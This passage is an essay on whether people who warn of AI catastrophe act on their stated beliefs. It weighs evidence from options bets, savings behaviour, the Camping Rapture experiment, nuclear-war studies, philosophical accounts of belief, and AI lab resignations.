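Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* that believers can keep their shares and add put options, contracts that pay if a share or index falls below a set price before a set date. He recommends puts well "out of the money", with a set price far below today's. They are cheap because they pay only after a severe fall. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and treating the money as an unnecessary insurance premium if the fear proves mistaken. He thinks most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the holder could cash in. He isn't impressed by believers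 who own AI shares, because shares offer a normal return even to someone completely wrong about AI.

Somebody on Twitter argued that AIs will already control all infrastructure by the time any humans start worrying about a takeover. Tyler Cowen replied in his Marginal Revolution post *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* that the person saying this is already a worried human. If the problems multiply in public, for instance through cyberattacks, he sees no reason why other people and the markets wouldn't notice.

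This is a good reply to anyone who expects years of public disasters and a calm market throughout. It is weaker against someone who expects investors to notice the danger but keep buying because AI companies' profits are growing even faster. Puts help only if investors' alarm outweighs the profits early enough for the holder to sell the puts and use the money.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raised further objections. Cowen replied that if it matters which shares a believer bets against, the risk can't be very systemic. He also said that buyers don't need ten-year contracts and should buy some puts even if they are unsure of the date. The first reply is convincing, since a put on a whole index removes the need to choose shares. But following the second costs money. If no crash comes, someone who spends $10,000 a year on puts for ten years gives up about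 $126,000 that they would have had by investing the money at 5%. Cowen rightly notes that people who pay for puts out of savings and then die suddenly will not have lowered their standard of living. However, they still bear the cost if they survive and there is no crash.

Small differences in outlook can determine whether the puts are worth buying. Suppose $5,000 buys puts that pay $100,000 if the market crashes within a year. The buyer breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5%, so the price implies roughly that chance, ignoring the extra that sellers usually charge for crash insurance. Suppose also that a believer sees a 20% chance of AI catastrophe over ten years, or about 2.2% a year, and thinks half of all catastrophes would begin with a crash that left time to collect. This adds 1.1 percentage points to the ordinary risk, for a total of 6.1%. The expected payout is then $6,100, and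 the puts look like a good buy.

But suppose the believer also shares Chivers's expectation of a boom, and so thinks the chance of an ordinary crash is only 3%. The total chance of a payout falls to 4.1% and the expected payout to $4,100, so they shouldn't buy the puts for $5,000. Buying would make sense only if they thought about nine in ten catastrophes would give investors a usable warning. For someone with a credence of 0.9 over ten years, who sees a 21% chance of catastrophe in the first year, one in ten would be enough. Someone who expects no warning has no AI-related reason to buy puts, even with a credence of 0.99. A refusal to buy puts therefore mostly tests whether someone expects a visible warning.

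In September, Yglesias (2026) gave a simpler answer in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. The investment advice he hears from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They think AI will transform the economy and that this has a nontrivial chance of causing extinction, but the first claim matters more to an investor. Some of them recommend out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay only if the market rises sharply. Cowen's complaint about easy bets doesn't apply to these options, because the buyer loses the whole premium if the market earns its normal return. But they test only the belief that AI will transform the economy, which is why Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the safety view isn't more clearly distinct from AI optimism.

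People who disagree about that belief can bet on it directly, because the bet settles while they are alive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in the United States grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, MacAskill's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks the probability of such growth is above 20%, or somewhat higher if they think a dollar would be worth less to them in such a boom.

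A bet against AI companies can be just as hard to interpret. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a campaigner named Remmelt bets on a crash because he thinks the companies are spending too much on data centers. If he wins, he intends to give the money to someone who will organise communities to resist the weakened companies. But he is betting that the market is a bubble, and someone who thought AI was harmless could make the same bet.

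Chow and colleagues argue that the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates. If they are right, the low long-term real rates of 2022 meant that either advanced AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. Someone who thought markets were wrong could bet on rates rising, but would profit only if other investors came to agree while there was still time to spend the money.

### A doomsday with a date

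Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, announced that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this in *The Economics of Faith* to test whether Camping's followers believed him.

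In the two weeks before the date, the researchers recruited followers outside Camping's Bible study meetings and offered them a choice between $5 now and a larger sum in four weeks. Each participant looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. A coin toss decided whether the participant's choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew a ball. If the participant had circled the amount on it, they received a check for that amount dated four weeks ahead. If not, they received $5 immediately. Since the draw set the amount, nobody could gain by misstating the smallest sum they would wait for.

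People might also be unwilling to wait because they are impatient, confused or distrustful of the researchers. For comparison, the team made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day, but they believe nobody can know the date.

The two groups' answers barely overlapped. Of the 23 followers in the final sample, 22 preferred $5 now to any amount up to $500 later, and the other wanted at least $200 to wait. The median among the 29 Adventists was $7. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, someone who turned down $500 was at least 98.6% confident in the prophecy. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded that such groups "really mean it, at least in the experimental context".

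That caution is reasonable, because the sample was small and about half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part. The stakes were also modest. Participants who were willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect about $79 if their choice counted, so insisting on the $5 cost them about $74. When the choice had a 50% chance of counting, the expected cost was $37. A follower with private doubts might pay that to feel loyal, especially if they thought salvation required complete faith. But some participants' choices had only a 6% chance of counting, which cut the expected cost to about $5, and followers in both groups answered in much the same way. They also chose in private, so unlike Colbourn, they had no audience to impress.

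Cheaper credit undermines Caplan's test but not this one. A follower with even slight doubts could have spent $5 of their own money and waited for as much as $500, a return no bank offers.

The test worked because the prophecy had a date and its followers were almost certain of it. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe within ten years at 20%, with a constant hazard, should put it at about 0.17% for the next four weeks. This would raise the median Adventist's price for waiting from $7 to $7.01. Even Bloom's professor, who puts the ten-year probability at 99%, would ask for only about $7.25. The Adventists' own answers varied far more than that, with an average of about $20. A longer wait would make the professor's belief easier to detect, but it wouldn't help much with the person at 20%, whose answers would look like slight impatience, just as their savings do.

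The Adventists are the closer parallel to most people who warn of AI catastrophe. On average, they put the chance of Judgment Day coming within their lifetime at about 40%. Yet their choices were within the range that laboratory studies find for people in general, and no one could have guessed from those choices alone that they expected a Judgment Day at all.

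## When people do not act on what they believe

Suppose Bloom's professor does save for retirement, as much as colleagues who expect no catastrophe, and no employer matches his contributions. Hardly any attitude to old age would justify saving that much at a 0.99 credence in catastrophe, so his behavior doesn't match what he says he believes. He may be insincere, or he may believe it and fail to act on it, as people sometimes do. An observer can tell which only by looking at what else he does.

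If a speaker's warnings are insincere, he would probably give a lower figure to people he has no reason to impress. Cynics say that AI companies' warnings are insincere too, and are meant as advertising or as a way to get rivals banned. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also points out that the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey were mostly academics with no company ties, and that more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the warnings are not a sales tactic, but people with nothing to sell may still exaggerate for attention.

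If the cause is akrasia, the professor should agree that he saves too much and wish he didn't. But akrasia usually tempts people to enjoy themselves now, which his credence already gives him reason to do. It could explain why he never fills in the form to stop an automatic deduction, but hardly why he would raise his contributions.

Normalcy bias is the tendency to carry on as usual despite understanding a warning. It predicts that people will change their behavior when a danger becomes vivid, even if their estimate of its likelihood stays the same. Something like this happened after American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war, in November 1983. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviews the many studies of its effects. People thought about nuclear war more often and contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information, but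 the extra attention faded within weeks. Their estimates of the likelihood of war did not change.

If conformity explains the gap between belief and action, the gap should appear mainly in choices that other people can see, and it should be smaller among like-minded people. The workplace that Tobes heard about, where nobody took more than the minimum pension, fits this prediction. A believer may also live an ordinary life on purpose, because politicians and funders are less likely to listen to someone who has sold his house and bought a bunker. His conduct may be fully consistent with his belief once this loss of influence is taken into account.

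Others do nothing because they think nothing they do will help. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These results are consistent, because giving up a chatbot would not noticeably reduce anyone's chance of extinction. *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War* (Fuld and Nevin, 1988) attributes the general inaction over nuclear war to a sense that individual action does not matter. If this is right, people should start to act once they see something effective to do, even if they are no more pessimistic than before.

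### Whether belief requires action

Some philosophers would deny that people can believe one thing and consistently act as if another were true. Robert Stalnaker argued in *Inquiry* (1984) that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. On this view, a professor who consistently behaves as if he had a long future thinks catastrophe is unlikely, whatever he says on stage. But dispositions show up across many choices, so even a critic who accepts Stalnaker's account has to look at more than the professor's pension. If the professor had also left a better job to work on AI safety, his pension would be one exception to a pattern that otherwise fits what he says.

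Tamar Szabó Gendler's "Alief and Belief" (2008) distinguishes belief from what she calls alief, an automatic response that combines associations, feelings and impulses to act. A visitor on the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon can believe that it will hold and still tremble. Conversely, someone who thinks the danger from AI is great might carry on as normal because a quiet street and a monthly payslip make him feel safe. Alief could plausibly explain his habits, but it is a less plausible explanation for taking out a thirty-year mortgage, because he has weeks to think that decision over.

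Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that some of these cases have no yes-or-no answer. In "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs" (2010), he imagines Juliet, a teacher who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but who is more surprised when a black student makes a good comment than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel says she is in between believing and not believing. If the professor is like Juliet, his critic and his defenders are both wrong to give a yes-or-no answer about whether he believes his warning. They would do better to describe what he says, feels and does, and under what conditions.

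Yudkowsky's "Belief in Belief" (2007) describes someone who thinks they ought to believe something and mistakes that for believing it. His example, adapted from Carl Sagan, is a man who says there is an invisible dragon in his garage. When a visitor suggests throwing flour into the air to reveal its outline, the man immediately answers that flour passes through the dragon. He must already expect the flour to show nothing, because he has the excuse ready.

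The same test works on people who warn about AI. If the professor's credence in catastrophe within ten years is 0.99, and the risk stays constant from year to year, he should see a 37% chance of catastrophe in the next twelve months. If he confidently expects an ordinary year, and expects to feel the same next year, he probably doesn't hold the credence he states. Someone who states 0.2 can expect an ordinary year without contradicting themselves.

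### Preferences, constraints and arguments one cannot refute

Caplan and Alexander have argued for years about what people's behavior reveals, in the context of mental illness. In "The Economics of Szasz" (2006), Caplan proposed that if a strong enough incentive changes what someone does, they were able to act differently all along and preferred not to. By this test, an alcoholic who would stay sober with a gun to his head drinks because he has an unusual preference for alcohol, not because he is unable to stop. Alexander replied, first in "Contra Caplan on Mental Illness" (2015), that this ignores the difference between what people want on reflection and the urges they have to live with. Many patients seek treatment because they want to be rid of an urge.

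The professor could certainly cancel his pension if someone held a gun to his head, so his saving is a preference by Caplan's test. But he may prefer to keep saving because he thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely, or because he dreads the paperwork and the conversation with his wife, and the test doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Using Alexander's distinction, we could look for signs that he is trying to change, such as asking someone else to handle the forms. Without such signs, Caplan's simpler reading becomes more likely.

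Alexander also gave a reason for deliberately not acting on an argument. In "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", he recalls being convinced by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, then equally convinced by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that he should ignore such arguments and stick with the accepted view. He adds that he has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that we live in a computer simulation, but has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

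People who reason like this about AI should adjust the number they announce as well as their conduct. Suppose someone can't find a flaw in an argument that implies a credence of 0.9, but thinks only one in five arguments that seem this convincing to them is sound. Without the argument, they would say 0.02. Their credence should be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.2. If they announce 0.9 but save as someone with a credence of 0.2 would, their saving is reasonable but the number they announced is misleading. A computer science professor can't rely on this defence as easily as a layperson, because judging arguments about computers is closer to his job.

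### People who expected an early death or a nuclear war

Researchers know the risk of inheriting Huntington's disease, a brain disease that shortens life. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation, and an inexpensive genetic test can show whether they do. In "Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing" (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Untested people made decisions about children, saving and work as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. But the untested were also too optimistic when asked about their chances, so their choices were consistent with their stated beliefs, though not with their actual risk.

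People with a terminal diagnosis have less reason for optimism about how long they will live. Wojciech Kopczuk's "Bequest and Tax Planning" (2007) used American estate tax returns to study how wealthy people behaved shortly before death. Those who died after an illness of months or years left estates 15–20% smaller than expected, compared with 5–10% smaller after an illness of days or weeks. Kopczuk attributes the reduction to last-minute tax planning, not to medical bills or lost income. Most of the money still stayed in the estates, and he concludes that people wanted to hold on to their wealth while alive more than they wanted to pass it on efficiently. The parallel with AI catastrophe is incomplete, because these people had heirs who could use whatever was left.

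The fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison to the fear of AI catastrophe, because nuclear war threatened people's heirs too. Fiske draws on more than 50 studies from 1945 onwards. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Fiske compares them to a friend who goes on with her normal life despite a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer, which some people call brave and others call denial.

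A one-third chance of nuclear war spread evenly over forty years is about 1% a year, close to what Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade implies for AI. Most of the public told pollsters that they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons but did nothing else, such as writing to politicians, signing petitions or giving money. Antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger attitudes than everyone else. They differed most clearly in thinking about nuclear war more often and believing that citizens could help prevent it.

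Fiske counted political action and preparations such as shelters. Saving is less visible, and some evidence suggests that people did save less when they saw a greater threat of nuclear war. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of private saving in the postwar United States. His measures of the threat included the amount of press coverage and the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* show how close they think disaster is. In every version of the model, a greater threat went with much lower saving. Slemrod did not consider this conclusive, and the clock is a weak measure. The editors moved it only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, so many other changes in the economy could have coincided with its movements.

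Russett and Slemrod avoided that problem by comparing individuals within the same year. More fearful people were less likely to save, and they planned to save less in the future relative to what they already saved. But by 1989 the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher had fallen from 52% to 29%, and the national personal saving rate had fallen too. If fear strongly influenced saving, the rate would probably have risen, unless something stronger was pulling it down. The effect on individuals may be real but modest, and some people who appeared to do nothing about nuclear war may have been saving less.

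### Calm

In November 2026, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote that there was "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that AI misalignment would "prevent you from going about life normally" within a year. Misalignment means AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Shlegeris included cases where "you are dead or enslaved" and cases of "collateral damage related to all this", such as the release of bioweapons or the start of major wars. The 20% therefore covers much more than AI catastrophe, and someone who expects a war needs stored food and may need savings more than ever.

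In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) recounts how the *New York Times* reporter Joe Bernstein questioned how anyone could expect an apocalypse and respond with a long, carefully worded tweet. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers who warn of catastrophe are sincere and thinks they have trained themselves to keep a cool head. But he says he and most people would lose their minds if they saw a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year. He contrasts the researchers with members of the protest group Stop AI, whose belief he says nobody doubts. Some of them have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates or lived in homeless shelters.

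Shlegeris's estimate includes outcomes milder than extinction, and Hubinger's implies a chance of about 1% in the first year, so neither of the estimates Wennerberg discusses is a 10–50% chance of extinction next year. A 1% chance is roughly the risk a 60-year-old American man has of dying from any cause within a year. Most men of that age are not frantic about this risk, although the death of everyone would be far worse than their own.

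People can also stay calm while believing strongly in a danger and taking drastic action against it. Survivalists in the 1980s thought nuclear war was relatively probable and stocked shelters for it, but Fiske reports that they did not say they were worried. They expected to survive. Even antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for only several minutes a day.

Researchers also have a professional reason to sound measured. Coxon, in a post that Smith reproduces, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Coxon is one insider arguing a case. If the account is accurate, these people are doing the opposite of what we would expect from pretenders, who should sound more alarmed in public than in private. A pretender who wanted attention would also have little reason to sound calm, so a measured tone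 should barely change a judge's view of someone's sincerity.

### Giving up money and jobs

Sacrifices are better evidence, but they depend on more than credence. Someone who takes a pay cut to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe must think both that catastrophe is likely enough to justify the sacrifice and that their work could help. A person with a credence of 0.1 who thinks their career has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe has as much reason to make the sacrifice as a person with a credence of 0.5 who puts that chance at one in 50,000. Soares and Yudkowsky say that Soares took his pay cut because the problem seemed important and because few other people were working on it, which affects how much one more person could achieve. The cut is strong evidence that he took the danger seriously in 2014, but not that his credence was above 50% then, or is now.

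When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed he would lose equity he had already earned, worth about $1.7 million and at least 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested equity, and he kept his. His refusal is still good evidence of what he believed, because he expected to lose the money when he made it. This kind of sacrifice also separates believers from pretenders, because believers expect to lose less by it. If the money was meant for old age, someone who put the chance of catastrophe before then at 50% would expect to lose half its value, while a pretender would expect to lose all of it.

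It is harder to say what Coxon gave up. Osterhout (2026), in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, quotes a sceptical reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who said Coxon had been in the job for six weeks. If that is right, Coxon may have had few Anthropic shares to lose, though he still gave up a salary and the shares he would have earned. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, reports that Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Since he had already changed jobs over safety, it is less likely that he resigned for the attention.

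People remember these cases because the employees spoke publicly, and those who left quietly don't get counted. We also learn little from the resignations about the people who stay. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of believers at AI companies resign in public and no pretenders do. A public resignation would then prove that an employee was sincere, but someone who started with even odds that an employee was sincere should still be 49.5% sure after learning that the employee had stayed.

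Critics give much more weight to a decision to stay. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in November that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" on an AI takeover. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, says that Christiano's board seat undermines the warning, and asks why researchers who believed such things would not spend every waking hour ripping wires out of the walls. One answer is that other people would repair the damage. A board member may also reasonably think that he can do more to reduce the risk from inside the organization.

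Thompson complains more broadly that the industry's leaders ask the world to slow them down and then go back to building more powerful AI. Someone who thinks that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival could sincerely do both, but they should then support a limit that binds everyone. More than 1,000 people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter in July called "Pacing the Frontier", but signing a letter requires little sacrifice. The leaders' response to a binding limit that reduced their own companies' profits would be much better evidence of what they believe.

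### Checks a judge can apply

An observer can learn more from a change in someone's behavior than from the behavior at any one time. One person may save a lot because of a cautious upbringing and another very little because of low pay, but these influences usually stay the same when a credence changes. In the two-period model of saving, a rise in credence from 0.1 to 0.5 over ten years should cut the share saved from 47% to 33%. If someone announces such a rise but changes nothing about their saving, work or anything else over the next few years, insincerity and normalcy bias both become more likely. This check requires a dated record of the person's earlier belief. It is useless for small changes, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut saving by only three percentage points.

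How someone treats other risks they acknowledge can help separate these two explanations. A parent who admits that they might die young but has no will or life insurance probably neglects AI risk for the same reasons. If another parent is well insured, tests their smoke alarms and never misses a medical appointment, but ignores AI, a low credence in AI catastrophe is a better explanation. The comparison is fair only if the other risks are about as hard to act on, and many are easier, since a parent can buy life insurance in an afternoon but can do nothing comparable to protect their family from extinction.

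Finally, a judge should ask whether someone made a sacrifice in private, because a public one can bring admiration, donations or a book contract, which a pretender would also enjoy. Zvi Mowshowitz says that employees of the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy, paid nothing into their pensions because they thought they would be dead before they could use the money. If payroll records confirmed this story, they would be better evidence of what the planners believed than any speech. Private acts are hard to find, and a believer who publishes their bank statements to answer a critic is no longer acting in private, though the choices they made before anyone asked would still count as evidence.
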